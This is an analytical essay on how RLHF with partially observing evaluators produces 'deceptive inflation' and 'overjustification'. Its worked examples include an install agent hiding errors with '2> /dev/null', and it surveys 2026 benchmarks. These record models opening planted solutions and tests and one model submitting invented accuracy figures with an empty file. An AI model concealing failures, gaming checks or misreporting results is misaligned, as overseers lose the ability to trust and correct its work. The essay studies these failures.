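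In the robot example, the honest attempt has $J = 3.6$ and $J_{\text{obs}} = 0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, and hovering has $J = 0$ and $J_{\text{obs}} = 3$. The right side of the equation is 0.3 + 3.6 = 3.9. On the left, the overestimation error rises by 3 and the underestimation error falls by 0.9, for the same total of 3.9. Hovering therefore meets the definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification, even though the robot has justified nothing. Its underestimation error fell only because it produces no real grips for the evaluator to underrate. $\bar{E}^-$ can fall because the evaluator has learned more about good work or because there is less good work, and the definition of overjustification does not distinguish between the two.

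### Where the strict inequality comes from

The theorem requires that $\pi^*$ is not optimal under $J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose that gripping never fails and that the evaluator always takes an apparent grip for a real one and rates it 4. Gripping and hovering then tie at $J_{\text{obs}} = 4$, and training may settle on either. If it settles on hovering, the overestimation error rises from 0 to 4, but $J_{\text{obs}}$ does not rise, so this is not deceptive inflation. The underestimation error is 0 for both policies, so it is not overjustification either, even though the robot has stopped gripping the ball.

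The paper's appendix restates the theorem without this condition, and the tied robot is a counterexample to that version. It also reverses one inequality, giving the trained policy a higher true value than the optimum. Both look like slips, and the main-text version is correct.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* restates the result in a form that survives ties. Let $\Delta(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$ be the net amount by which the evaluator overrates a policy. Then

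$$\Delta(\pi^*_{\text{obs}}) - \Delta(\pi^*) \;\geq\; J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*_{\text{obs}})$$

An inferior policy can rank first only if the increase in evaluation error is at least as large as the loss in true value. For the hovering robot, the increase is 3.9 and the loss is 3.6; in the tied case, both are 4. Unlike Theorem 4.5, the inequality quantifies the error, but it doesn't distinguish between hiding failures and giving up true value to display success.

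### Training without a reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lang and colleagues argue that this does not avoid either failure. DPO is a special case of inverse preference learning, and Hejna and Sadigh proved in 2023 that this method converges to a policy that maximises the implicit reward that best fits the comparisons. When evaluators compare partial views, the best-fitting return is $G_{\text{obs}}$, and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

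### How much of the theorem is algebra

Emmons told Filan that he thought the trade-off did not depend on RLHF, though he wanted to check the mathematics. The proof confirms this. After the step that connects RLHF to $J_{\text{obs}}$, it uses only the fact that $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are averages of two functions over the same episodes, so any two functions would work. For example, if $G_{\text{obs}}$ were the average speed of traffic and $G$ the quality of the commute, the theorem would still imply deceptive inflation or overjustification, even though no one's beliefs are involved.

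With an arbitrary proxy, the labels also lose their meaning, because they depend on where the proxy's scale starts. Adding the same number to every score changes the errors but not the policies' ranking. The table shows how shifting every learned score by 4 affects the hovering robot, compared with the honest attempt.

| Learned scores (apparent grip, lost ball) | Rise in $\bar{E}^+$ | Fall in $\bar{E}^-$ | Verdict on hovering |
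|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 0.9 | Both failures |
| 7 and 4 | 3.9 | 0 | Deceptive inflation only |
| −1 and −4 | 0 | 3.9 | Overjustification only |

The robot's behaviour and the training incentive are identical in all three rows. Reading the proxy as a belief gives a reason to treat only the top row as correct, because its scores are the evaluator's expected returns, in the same units and with the same zero as the true returns. But RLHF recovers the observation return only up to an additive constant, so nobody can tell from a trained reward model alone which of the two failures has occurred. An experimenter also has to know, or elicit, what the evaluator thinks the episodes are worth.

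The theorem therefore only classifies failures after training has gone wrong. It does not predict when training will go wrong, which depends on the environment. It also does not show that missing information caused the failure, because the same algebra would apply to an evaluator who saw everything but misjudged it.

The theorem's generality also makes it useful outside RLHF. Filan observed that the same two failures follow if people pick whichever system looks best to them, even if the agent isn't trying to look good. Emmons expected the theorem to fail for an arbitrary reference policy, but the lemma behind it holds for any reference policy that is truly better than the new policy and looks worse. An earlier version of the same agent would qualify if further training raised its apparent value and lowered its true value.

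### Misleading and suboptimal are different things

The theorem does not imply that the evaluator overrates every badly trained policy, as Example D.7 in the paper by Lang and colleagues shows. An agent chooses among four actions, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each of which normally leads to the outcome of the same name, though one sometimes leads to a different outcome. The evaluator cannot tell outcome $a$ from $b$, or $c$ from $d$, and considers all four equally likely beforehand, so it gives both outcomes in a pair their average reward. The numbers below are invented to fit the paper's conditions.

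| True rewards of $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ | Slip | Training picks | Rating and true reward of that outcome | Truly best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −10, 2, 1 | $d$ leads to $b$ 5% of the time | $c$ | 1.5 and 2 | $a$ |
| 3, −10, 2, 4 | $d$ leads to $b$ 5% of the time | $c$ | 3 and 2 | $d$ |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | $a$ leads to $d$ half of the time | $b$ | 3.5 and 3 | $b$ |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | $b$ leads to $d$ half of the time | $a$ | 3.5 and 4 | $a$ |

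All four combinations occur. In the top row, the agent's action is better than it looks but isn't the best available. The best action produces the same picture as a disaster, so it looks terrible. In the third row, the agent's action looks better than it is, but it is still better for the evaluator than any other action.

The top two rows differ only in the true reward of $d$, an outcome that the agent never brings about. Training picks $c$ in both rows because $c$ always produces the better observation, while $d$ occasionally fails to. But changing the reward of $d$ changes the reward that the evaluator infers from that observation, so the agent goes from underrated to overrated. Lang and colleagues conclude that $J_{\text{obs}}$ does not select for misleadingness as such.

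An auditor who uncovers the hidden part of the state cannot tell whether an agent is at fault just by checking whether it did better or worse than its rating. The theorem is about how the errors change relative to the true optimum, so the auditor also needs some idea of what a better agent would have done. In the top row, the optimum $a$ has an underestimation error of 6.5 and the chosen action has an error of 0.5. The trained agent gives up a reward of 1 to avoid looking disastrous, so the name overjustification fits well in this case.

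### Is "deceptive" the right word?

In ordinary speech, deception is intentional. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* states that a person can mislead others by accident but cannot deceive them by accident. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), this is also the standard view among philosophers. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) use a condition that is easier to test, which is that a deceiver must privately keep an accurate representation of the facts while giving out false information. They ask researchers to be careful with the word when no experiment has established this. They compare current research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers saw human abilities in animals that were mostly signing to get treats.

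The agent in Lang and colleagues' model receives the full state, so it has accurate information. But the definition does not require it to represent the evaluator's beliefs or anything else, and a fixed list of instructions could satisfy both conditions. Emmons told Filan that the definition deliberately leaves out the agent's mental processes, and that an agent counts as deceptive if it learns by trial and error to give people worse beliefs because doing so increases its reward.

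Park and colleagues defend the same choice at more length. Whether AI systems have beliefs, desires or goals is controversial, and they do not think research on the harm should wait for an answer. They focus on whether the false beliefs a system causes are a coincidence or part of a pattern that promotes some outcome of its training. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, give three observable signs of such a pattern: the false signal becomes more likely as it is rewarded more, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. On this account, a chatbot that invents a reference and happens to please a user has made an error. It is deceptive only if inventing references has become a dependable way of winning approval.

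This reply works for the grasping robot, whose hovering spread because evaluators mistook it for a grip. Hovering would have earned nothing had they seen the gap. The reply works less well for some other cases that the formal definition covers. Emmons considered a robot that opens a refrigerator in front of a person who, strangely, concludes that it has cleaned the house. The overestimation error and the apparent value both rise, though the robot produced the effect by accident. He answered that the definition matches intuition best for policies produced by an optimisation process, which would keep opening the refrigerator only if that earned a better rating. The definition itself does not mention optimisation, but the theorem adds it by applying the label to the policy that training favours. Even then, the two conditions need not be connected. An agent meets both if it earns nearly all of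 its extra rating by displaying good work and also overstates a little.

The word "deceptive" is defensible as a technical term for trained policies, but misleading if it suggests that the policy plans to deceive. A person who deceives on purpose and gets caught will probably look for another trick, whereas a policy that learned to hover would acquire one only if further training rewarded it. Lang and colleagues distinguish their result from *deceptive alignment*, a hypothetical scenario in which an AI system pretends to share human goals while planning a takeover, and from work that defines deception as intentional. Their theorem requires only an evaluator with a mistaken belief and an optimiser that benefits from it.

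## A worked example: an agent that installs software

Lang and colleagues illustrate their theorem with two tasks in which an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. Both tasks are small enough to work out the true and apparent value of every policy by hand. In Example A, the agent first installs the drivers that let a computer's operating system use its graphics card, and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running general computations on the card.

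### What the log leaves out

Installing the drivers always works and is worth 1. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability $p$. Success is worth 10 and failure −5, because a failed installation can leave the system worse than before. The agent can run the installation in the ordinary way, which records the outcome in the log, or add `2> /dev/null` to the command. This discards error messages, which programs send through a separate channel from their normal output, so the log still records a success but shows nothing if the installation fails.

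A suppressed failure is worth $-5-r$, where $r$ measures how much more the evaluator dislikes a failure when the agent conceals it. There is no discounting.

Suppose the log confirms the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and suppressed the error, for a return of $1-5-r = -4-r$. Let $h$ be the probability that the evaluator assigns to the hidden failure, which we can call the evaluator's suspicion. The silent log then looks worth

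$$h(-4-r) + (1-h)\cdot 1 = 1 - h(5+r)$$

The other logs cause no error. An open success and a success with error suppression produce the same log, but both have a return of 11, so it doesn't matter which one the evaluator assumes happened.

The training signal can favor a suppressed failure over an open one, even when the suppressed failure has the lower return. With $r = 1$ and a suspicion of 0.5, an openly failed installation has a return of −4, which the evaluator estimates correctly. A suppressed failure has a return of −5, but the evaluator estimates it as −2. At $\beta = 1$, an evaluator who saw everything would prefer the open failure 73% of the time, while one who sees only the log prefers the suppressed failure 88% of the time.

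### Three policies, three cases

Only three policies matter. The agent could also skip the drivers, but CUDA would then always fail, and each policy that skips them has lower true and apparent values than its counterpart below.

| Policy | True value $J$ | Apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | $1$ | $1 - h(5+r)$ |
| Install CUDA openly | $15p - 4$ | $15p - 4$ |
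| Install CUDA with errors suppressed | $15p - 4 - (1-p)\,r$ | $11p + (1-p)\big(1 - h(5+r)\big)$ |

The open installation has the same value in both columns because its log always shows what happened. Suppression incurs a penalty of $r$ whenever the installation fails, so its true value is never higher than the open installation's. The apparent value of suppression is 11 if the installation succeeds and the value of a silent log if it fails.

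The next table sets $r = 1$ and gives the true value, then the apparent value, of each policy.

| Success chance | Suspicion | Stop | Install openly | Suppress errors | Truly best | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, −2 | 3.5, 3.5 | 3, 4.5 | Install openly | Suppress errors |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, −4.4 | −2.5, −2.5 | −3.4, −2.9 | Stop | Install openly |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1, −2 | −2.5, −2.5 | −3.4, −0.7 | Stop | Suppress errors |

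In the first case, the installation is worth attempting, and the agent attempts it with error messages switched off. The overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5, since half of the attempts fail and the evaluator overrates each failure by 3. The apparent value rises from 3.5 to 4.5, while the true value falls by only 0.5. This is deceptive inflation but not overjustification, because the evaluator never underrated the installation with error messages on.

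In the second case, CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should not try to install it. But the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, so it scores an agent that rightly stops at −4.4. Installing openly usually produces a visible failure, which the evaluator scores slightly higher, at −4. The agent therefore attempts an installation that it should have skipped, for a true value of −2.5. The evaluator's underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 while the true value falls by 3.5, which is overjustification. The agent conceals nothing, yet it loses seven times as much true value as the deceptive agent in the first case.

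The third case has the same low chance of success but a more trusting evaluator. Now the suppressed installation wins, with a true value of −3.4. This outcome is deceptive inflation, as Lang and colleagues describe it, because the overestimation error rises from 0 to 2.7. It also meets their definition of overjustification, because the underestimation error falls from 3 to 0 when the agent gives up the policy that the evaluator underrated.

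### How much suspicion is enough

The open and the suppressed installation look identical when they succeed. They differ only when they fail, which happens with probability $1-p$. The open failure then looks worth −4 and the suppressed one $1 - h(5+r)$. The difference in apparent value is therefore

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\text{suppress}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\text{open}) = (1-p)\big[5 - h(5+r)\big]$$

The success chance scales this difference but does not affect its sign. Training prefers suppression if

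$$h < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

and prefers the open installation if $h$ is larger. At $r = 1$ the threshold is 5/6, so an evaluator has to be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure before suppression stops paying. A visible failure costs 5, and silence has to look at least as bad as that. The threshold falls as concealment becomes more serious in the evaluator's eyes, to 50% at $r = 5$ and 20% at $r = 20$. At $r = 0$ it is 100%. The evaluator then doesn't mind concealment as such and loses no true value by it, but still overrates the result at any suspicion short of certainty.

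If the installation is worth attempting, enough suspicion does lead training to the right policy. The break-even point for attempting it is where $15p - 4 = 1$, or $p = 1/3$. Below that, the agent should stop after the drivers. Compare stopping with the suppressed installation:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\text{suppress}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\text{stop}) = p\big[10 + h(5+r)\big]$$

This is positive for every suspicion and every success chance above zero. If the suppressed installation succeeds, it looks much better than stopping. If it fails, its log is identical to that of an agent that stopped, although the failure lowers the true return by $5+r$. So stopping never has the highest apparent value. When $p$ is below 1/3, suspicion only affects which of the two wrong policies has the highest apparent value. Suppression does when suspicion is below the threshold, and the open installation does when it is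 above.

Distrust still has some value in that situation, since moving from the third case to the second raises the true value from −3.4 to −2.5. That is still 3.5 less than an agent that stopped would have delivered. Emmons agreed with Filan that overjustification can be seen as a tax on caution. In this example the evaluator bears the overjustification and gains little from the caution, which makes the agent report failures that should never have happened.

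The formulas also show why an evaluator could not settle on the right level of suspicion by observing the agent. If the agent always suppresses errors, every silent log hides a failure, and an accurate evaluator would raise its suspicion to 100%. Training would then favour the open installation. But an agent that installs openly never produces a silent log, so the evaluator has no evidence of what one would mean. If years of honest logs led the evaluator to lower its suspicion below 83%, training would favour suppression again. The evaluator therefore has to keep its suspicion from falling below 83%, even when the agent gives it no reason for distrust.

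An agent that correctly stops is in a worse position. None of its silent logs hides a failure, so an accurate evaluator would lower its suspicion to zero, and the suppressed installation would then look better by $10p$.

### When silence means success

In Example B, an empty log can hide a success instead of a failure. The agent installs Python, which is worth 1, and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. With default settings, the NumPy installer logs only errors, so a success leaves no message. With the `--verbose` option, it logs both errors and a long account of what it did, which proves a success but clutters the log. A silent success is worth 5, a verbose one $5-r$, and a failure −1.

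After the Python installation, a log that doesn't mention NumPy could mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent never tried to install it. Let $d$ be the probability that the evaluator assigns to successful installation. A higher $d$ means more trust in the agent, whereas a higher $h$ meant more suspicion. The evaluator values such a log at $1 + 5d$.

The true values are 1 for stopping after Python, $6p$ for the silent installation and $p(6-r)$ for the verbose one. With a success chance of $p = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, they are 1, 3 and 2.5.

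| Policy | True value | Apparent value at 90% trust | Apparent value at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Install NumPy silently | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Install NumPy verbosely | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Installing silently is the best policy, but it never has the highest apparent value. When it succeeds, its log is the same as that of an agent that did nothing, and when it fails, the evaluator sees an error. Its apparent value is therefore exactly $p$ times that of stopping. The same pattern appeared with the robot hand, where hovering produced the good picture more reliably than trying to grip.

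Training therefore chooses between stopping and the verbose installation. Stopping wins if $1 + 5d > p(6-r)$, which gives the threshold

$$d > \frac{p(6-r) - 1}{5}$$

or 0.3 for the values in the table. An evaluator with more trust than that gives the agent credit for a library that it never installed. The overestimation error at 90% trust is 4.5 and the true value falls from 3 to 1. The result is deceptive inflation, and formally also overjustification, since the small underestimation error of the silent installation, 0.25, disappears along with the installation.

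When trust is below 0.3, the agent installs NumPy and prints everything. At a trust of 0.1, the silent installation would have an underestimation error of 2.25. The verbose option removes this error but lowers true value by 0.5. This is a simple case of overjustification, since the agent does the work but the evaluator has to read a log they would rather not have seen. This failure and the deceptive agent's in the first case of Example A are equally severe, and they are the mildest in the two examples.

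In both examples, a sceptical evaluator ends up with a better policy than a trusting one. In Example A, scepticism leads the agent to log honestly, and in Example B it leads the agent to install NumPy, though with a cluttered log. Scepticism is enough to produce the right policy only in Example A, and only if the CUDA installation is likely enough to succeed.

### The simulations

Lang and colleagues checked these calculations by running ordinary RLHF on both examples with a simulated evaluator. They gave the learning algorithm all 28 pairs of distinct episodes and the exact probability that the evaluator would prefer one episode in each pair to the other. Example A has eight possible episodes, which make 28 pairs. The researchers fitted the reward model, a list with one number for each state, to these probabilities by logistic regression over 113,400 updates. They then computed the best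 policy for the learned rewards by value iteration, a planning method that works backwards from the end of an episode and needs a full description of the environment.

Their results table covers four settings for ordinary RLHF, all with $r = 1$: the first two cases of Example A above, and the high-trust and low-trust versions of Example B. In each setting, all ten training runs ended in the policy that the formulas predict, which was never the best policy. The table does not include the third case of Example A, so only the formulas support it.

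The researchers also varied the penalty $r$ and the evaluator's belief, with the success chance fixed at 0.5, and compared the point where the agent changed its behaviour with the calculated threshold. The two matched exactly in Example A. In Example B they matched in all but four cases, where the theory predicted that the agent would skip NumPy but it chose the verbose installation.

The form of the reward model is a likely reason for the exceptions. A list of state rewards can represent an observation return only if that return is a sum over states, as it happens to be in Example A. For $r = 1$ and a suspicion of 0.5, the table shows the rewards that exactly fit the evaluator's choices, with doing nothing set to zero.

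| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further happens | 0 | 0 |
| Drivers installed | 1 | 1 |
| CUDA installed | 10 | 13 |
| CUDA failed, error in the log | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error suppressed | −6 | 0 |

A suppressed failure is the worst state in the environment, but it gets the same learned reward as doing nothing because the two share a log. An evaluator who distrusts silence therefore can't rate the suppressed failure below doing nothing. The distrust lowers the learned reward for both by 3, which makes success and open failure look 3 better by comparison.

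No such list exists for Example B. The analysis by Lang and colleagues implies that the gap there between the observation return and the true return cannot be a sum of state rewards. Since the true return is such a sum, the observation return is not. The reward model could therefore only approximate the observation return, which can shift the point where the policy changes. Here the approximation affected the policy only near the threshold and did not lead to the right policy, which supports Lang's view that this complication does not change the basic picture.

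The close match is mainly a check on the algebra. The simulated evaluator chooses by the rule the formulas assume, the algorithm gets exact choice probabilities instead of a sample of choices, and the planner knows the environment. A real training run would add errors from all three sources. Because the simulation leaves these errors out, it rules out careless evaluators, scarce data and weak optimisation as causes of the failures. In Example A, the agent hides errors even though only the evaluator's view and belief are imperfect.

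The examples cannot show how often this would happen in practice. The break-even chance of 1/3 and the thresholds of 83% and 30% follow from rewards the designers chose. The designers also put error suppression on the agent's short list of actions, whereas a real agent would have to come across the trick often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it. Emmons told Filan that the paper assumes training arrives at the policy with the highest apparent value and does not analyse how it would get there.

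The evaluator is just as simplified. A single number represents all its beliefs about silent logs, while a person reviewing an agent's work would need some expectation about every kind of omission. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* argues that hand-specified beliefs like this do not carry over to open-ended tasks. Lang and colleagues call their examples intentionally simple and expect the effect to occur inside larger systems, such as in logs with thousands of lines. A missing error message would be harder to notice there than in a two-line log, so a suspicion of 83% seems a lot to expect from the log's reader.

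## Why fully observed simulators cannot produce these errors

The software agent could mislead its evaluator, or go out of its way to reassure them, only because the evaluator could not tell from the log exactly what had happened. Neither failure can occur in any environment where the evaluator sees the full state. Many testbeds for reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, compute the score from the full state. Agents still misbehave in them, but for other reasons, which require different fixes.

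### The proof

Suppose that no two possible episodes produce the same sequence of observations. Suppose also that the evaluator gives weight only to episodes that match the observations, so that $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$ is positive only if $\vec{O}(\vec{s}) = \vec{o}$. Lang and colleagues also make the second assumption in their software examples.

Take any episode $\vec{s}$. No other episode could have produced the observations $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$, so the evaluator gives $\vec{s}$ a probability of 1 and every other episode a probability of 0. The sum that defines the observation return then has a single term:

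$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B(\vec{s}\,' \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s}))\, G(\vec{s}\,') = G(\vec{s})$$

$E^+$ and $E^-$ measure the gap between $G_{\text{obs}}$ and $G$, so both are zero for every episode, and their averages are zero for every policy. It also follows that $J_{\text{obs}} = J$. Theorem 4.5 is about a trained policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$. No such policy exists when the two are equal, so the theorem is still true but never applies.

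Lang and colleagues treat full observability as a special case of their model, in which the observation function returns the state unchanged and the evaluator believes it is the true state. In this case, Corollary C.10 of their paper recovers the earlier result that comparisons determine the true return up to a constant.

Conditions weaker than full observability also rule out these errors. The evaluator only needs to distinguish whole episodes, not individual states. In the CUDA task, the start and end of an episode both print nothing, but the evaluator can tell them apart by their order. Episodes can even look identical if they have the same true return, like the two kinds of successful CUDA installation. But two episodes that look the same and have different returns must get the same score, as the grip and the hover did. If the evaluator considers only episodes consistent with the observations,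 the errors therefore disappear if and only if the observations determine the return.

The condition on the belief matters too. An evaluator who watched the robot hand from every side but still assumed that it always grips the ball would overrate a hand that only hovers. An evaluator with a complete log but no time to read it is in much the same position, because they haven't seen everything the log contains.

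An evaluator with a full view makes no errors on single episodes, whereas the errors of the evaluator who knows the policy only cancel on average. The evaluator with a full view doesn't need to know anything about the agent, and one fixed return function captures all of their judgments, so ordinary RLHF is enough.

### The software example with a full view

Suppose the evaluator of the CUDA task can inspect the computer after every command. If CUDA is missing, they know whether the installation failed or the agent never attempted it. Their suspicion $h$ is then 1 after a hidden failure and 0 after the agent has stopped. The formula for a silent log, $1 - h(5+r)$, gives the true returns of $-4-r$ after the failure and 1 after the stop.

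The table compares the apparent values for this evaluator with the earlier ones, again at $r = 1$.

| Success chance | What the evaluator reads | Stop | Install openly | Suppress errors | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The log, with 50% suspicion | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | Suppress errors |
| 0.5 | The state | 1 | 3.5 | 3 | Install openly |
| 0.1 | The log, with 90% suspicion | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 | Install openly |
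| 0.1 | The log, with 50% suspicion | −2 | −2.5 | −0.7 | Suppress errors |
| 0.1 | The state | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 | Stop |

Training now picks the best policy at both success chances. Suppressing errors scores $(1-p)r$ lower than installing openly, a gap equal to the true loss from hiding a failure. Training also picks the best policy in the NumPy task. The values of stopping, installing silently and installing verbosely become 1, 3 and 2.5, regardless of the evaluator's trust, so the agent has no reason to print an unwanted log.

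An experimenter who tested only with this evaluator would find nothing wrong with RLHF. The agent, the commands and the rewards are the same as before, and the agent can still discard error messages, but it gains nothing by doing so.

### Other reasons why a proxy goes wrong

Proxies still overrate some behaviour and underrate other behaviour in fully observed simulators. Pan and colleagues, whose traffic agent stopped a merging car to raise the average speed, sort their nine proxies by what is wrong with them. Some give the right goals the wrong weights, such as a traffic reward that penalises acceleration too little when the designer wants low emissions as well as short commutes. Others replace the goal with a different concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. One measures speed only near the merge.

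A simulation of diabetes care shows that a sensible proxy can still be the wrong one for some patients. The proxy measured medical risk, while the true reward was based on the cost to a patient with little money. Larger models lowered the risk of a dangerous drop in blood sugar but gave more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, their treatment cost the patient more than that of smaller models. The simulator contained everything needed to calculate this cost, but the researchers had deliberately left cost out of the proxy.

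Learned proxies can also go wrong because they were trained on too few labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a large "gold" model acts as the true reward, and the smaller proxy models receive the same prompts and responses that it scores. The proxies learn from pairs of responses in which the one with the higher gold score is marked, without random errors. With fewer than about 2,000 of these comparisons, they did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's labels. Beyond that point, more data improved the proxies and raised the gold scores of policies optimised against them.

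The gold score first rises and then falls as optimisation goes on. The researchers measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). One of their methods is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. Its gold score follows

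$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$.

Random noise in the proxy cannot alone explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score would keep rising, on average by half as much as the proxy score. The researchers attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

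They also note that human labellers may pick a response that only appears to match what they want, an error their setup leaves out. A footnote gives the robot hand as the example.

### A test for the cause

Unlike errors from these causes, an error caused by partial observability would remain even if a faultless evaluator gave unlimited labels on the same observations. A faultless evaluator correctly judges everything the observations determine, apart from random errors that reveal the strength of a preference. The evaluator need not know the agent's policy in advance.

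A faultless evaluator watching the whole simulation would correct the traffic agent's error, because it would see the car stuck on the ramp and mark the episode down. With the gold reward model, a proxy large enough to copy it would also remove the error, since the labels depend only on information the proxy has. In the software examples, the failures remained even though the simulations already had a faultless evaluator and exact choice probabilities. The grasping robot falls somewhere in between, since the video contained some depth cues.

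"The same observations" must mean everything the evaluator could consult, whether or not the formula uses it. Average speed alone doesn't reveal a stuck car, but Pan and colleagues also had the commute times. A city with only speed sensors would have the same formula but a different problem, because even careful analysis of the readings would not show how long people waited on the ramp.

Experimenters can approximate the test by first adding labels while keeping the view fixed, then widening the view while keeping the number of labels fixed. If extra labels leave the gap unchanged and a wider view closes it, the view is the cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* varies the number of labels but not the view. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the earlier paper found no explicit law for how the result improves with more data.

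### What the 2026 benchmarks score

Newer testbeds plant a shortcut in a task and count how often a language model takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) presents Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of 21 text games with a mock file system. One file may contain the solution, another the game's source code with a bug in it, and another the opponent's instructions. The reward is the ordinary result of the game, so a model that reads the solution and wins gets the same reward as one that works it out. A separate program flags when a model uses a planted shortcut. Across 12 models, the average rate of flagged runs was 17.2%.

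Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, apply the idea to 89 programming and system tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder marked off limits, and file watchers record every access. Each task's own tests still decide success. When the prompt contained no warning, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of its runs.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) separates the two scores more sharply. A grader outside the model's sandbox recomputes the right answer on hidden data, and a set of rules searches the complete log of commands and file accesses for exploits. In one task, which required building a prediction system in five steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, saw that it never loaded the finished system, and handed in invented accuracy figures with an empty file. The submission passed the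 visible check but failed the hidden recomputation.

In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), agents build statistical models and try to improve their score on a public test set. In one task, each data point belongs to a person or device whose records also appear in the training data. An agent can get an excellent public score by looking up the average for that person or device instead of predicting anything, but this fails on a held-out set with new ones. Two language-model judges that saw the agent's work and both scores classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking on average.

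| Testbed | Inputs to the true reward or the exploit check | Inputs to the proxy | Models anyone's belief? | Trains an agent on the proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues: hand-written proxies | Simulator variables, such as commute time | Other, fewer or differently weighted simulator variables | No | Yes |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*: gold reward model | Prompt and response | The same prompt and response | No | Yes |
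| Roth and colleagues: text games | The model's observations and actions | Result of the game | No | No |
| Roth and colleagues: terminal tasks | Access to planted files | Result of the task's tests | No | No |
| Thaman: tool use | Hidden data, and the full log | Visible checks, where a task has them | No | No |
| Prasad and colleagues: data analysis | Held-out data, and the record of the run | Public test data | No | No, but agents tune their solutions to it during a run |
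| Lang and colleagues: software installation | The state | The log | Yes | Yes |

The benchmarks with planted exploits measure how willing finished models are to cheat, and none of them trains a model on the flawed score. Thaman comes closest to measuring the effect of training by comparing two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, which was then trained mostly on worked examples, exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs, and R1-Zero, which was then trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Their later training differed entirely, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show what the evaluators in that training could see.

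An exploit can also be flagged without causing an overestimation error. In one of the terminal tasks, Anthropic's claude-opus-5 read the planted tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. The file watcher counts this as a hack, but a person who read the report would have known how the work was done.

The watchers also have a partial view, since they record only access to the planted files. A model that cheats in some other way counts as honest, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound. This is a modest flaw for measurement. But if a developer used the flags as a penalty in training, the developer would be treating every unflagged run as honest, and the agent would gain by finding shortcuts that the watchers don't record.

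### Proxies that leave something out

Some testbeds are hard to classify as either fully or partially observed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an agent in a world with $L$ attributes. People want more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent's proxy depends on only some of the $L$ attributes.

Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy counts, and score higher, so optimisation would not have settled. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which this makes people arbitrarily worse off, provided the neglected attributes can fall far enough.

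Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of these four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose that each attribute has a minimum of 0 and that the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 respectively (these starting values are invented).

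| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. The true value rises too at first, then falls below where it started.

Whether missing attributes amount to partial observability depends on why they are missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list reasons including engineering cost and difficulty of measurement, and regard community well-being as extremely hard to measure. If the designers could have included it but did not, a faultless evaluator would remove the error. If nobody can observe it, the case is much closer to that of the evaluator who reads only a log, which is why Lang and colleagues cite the paper as a related result.

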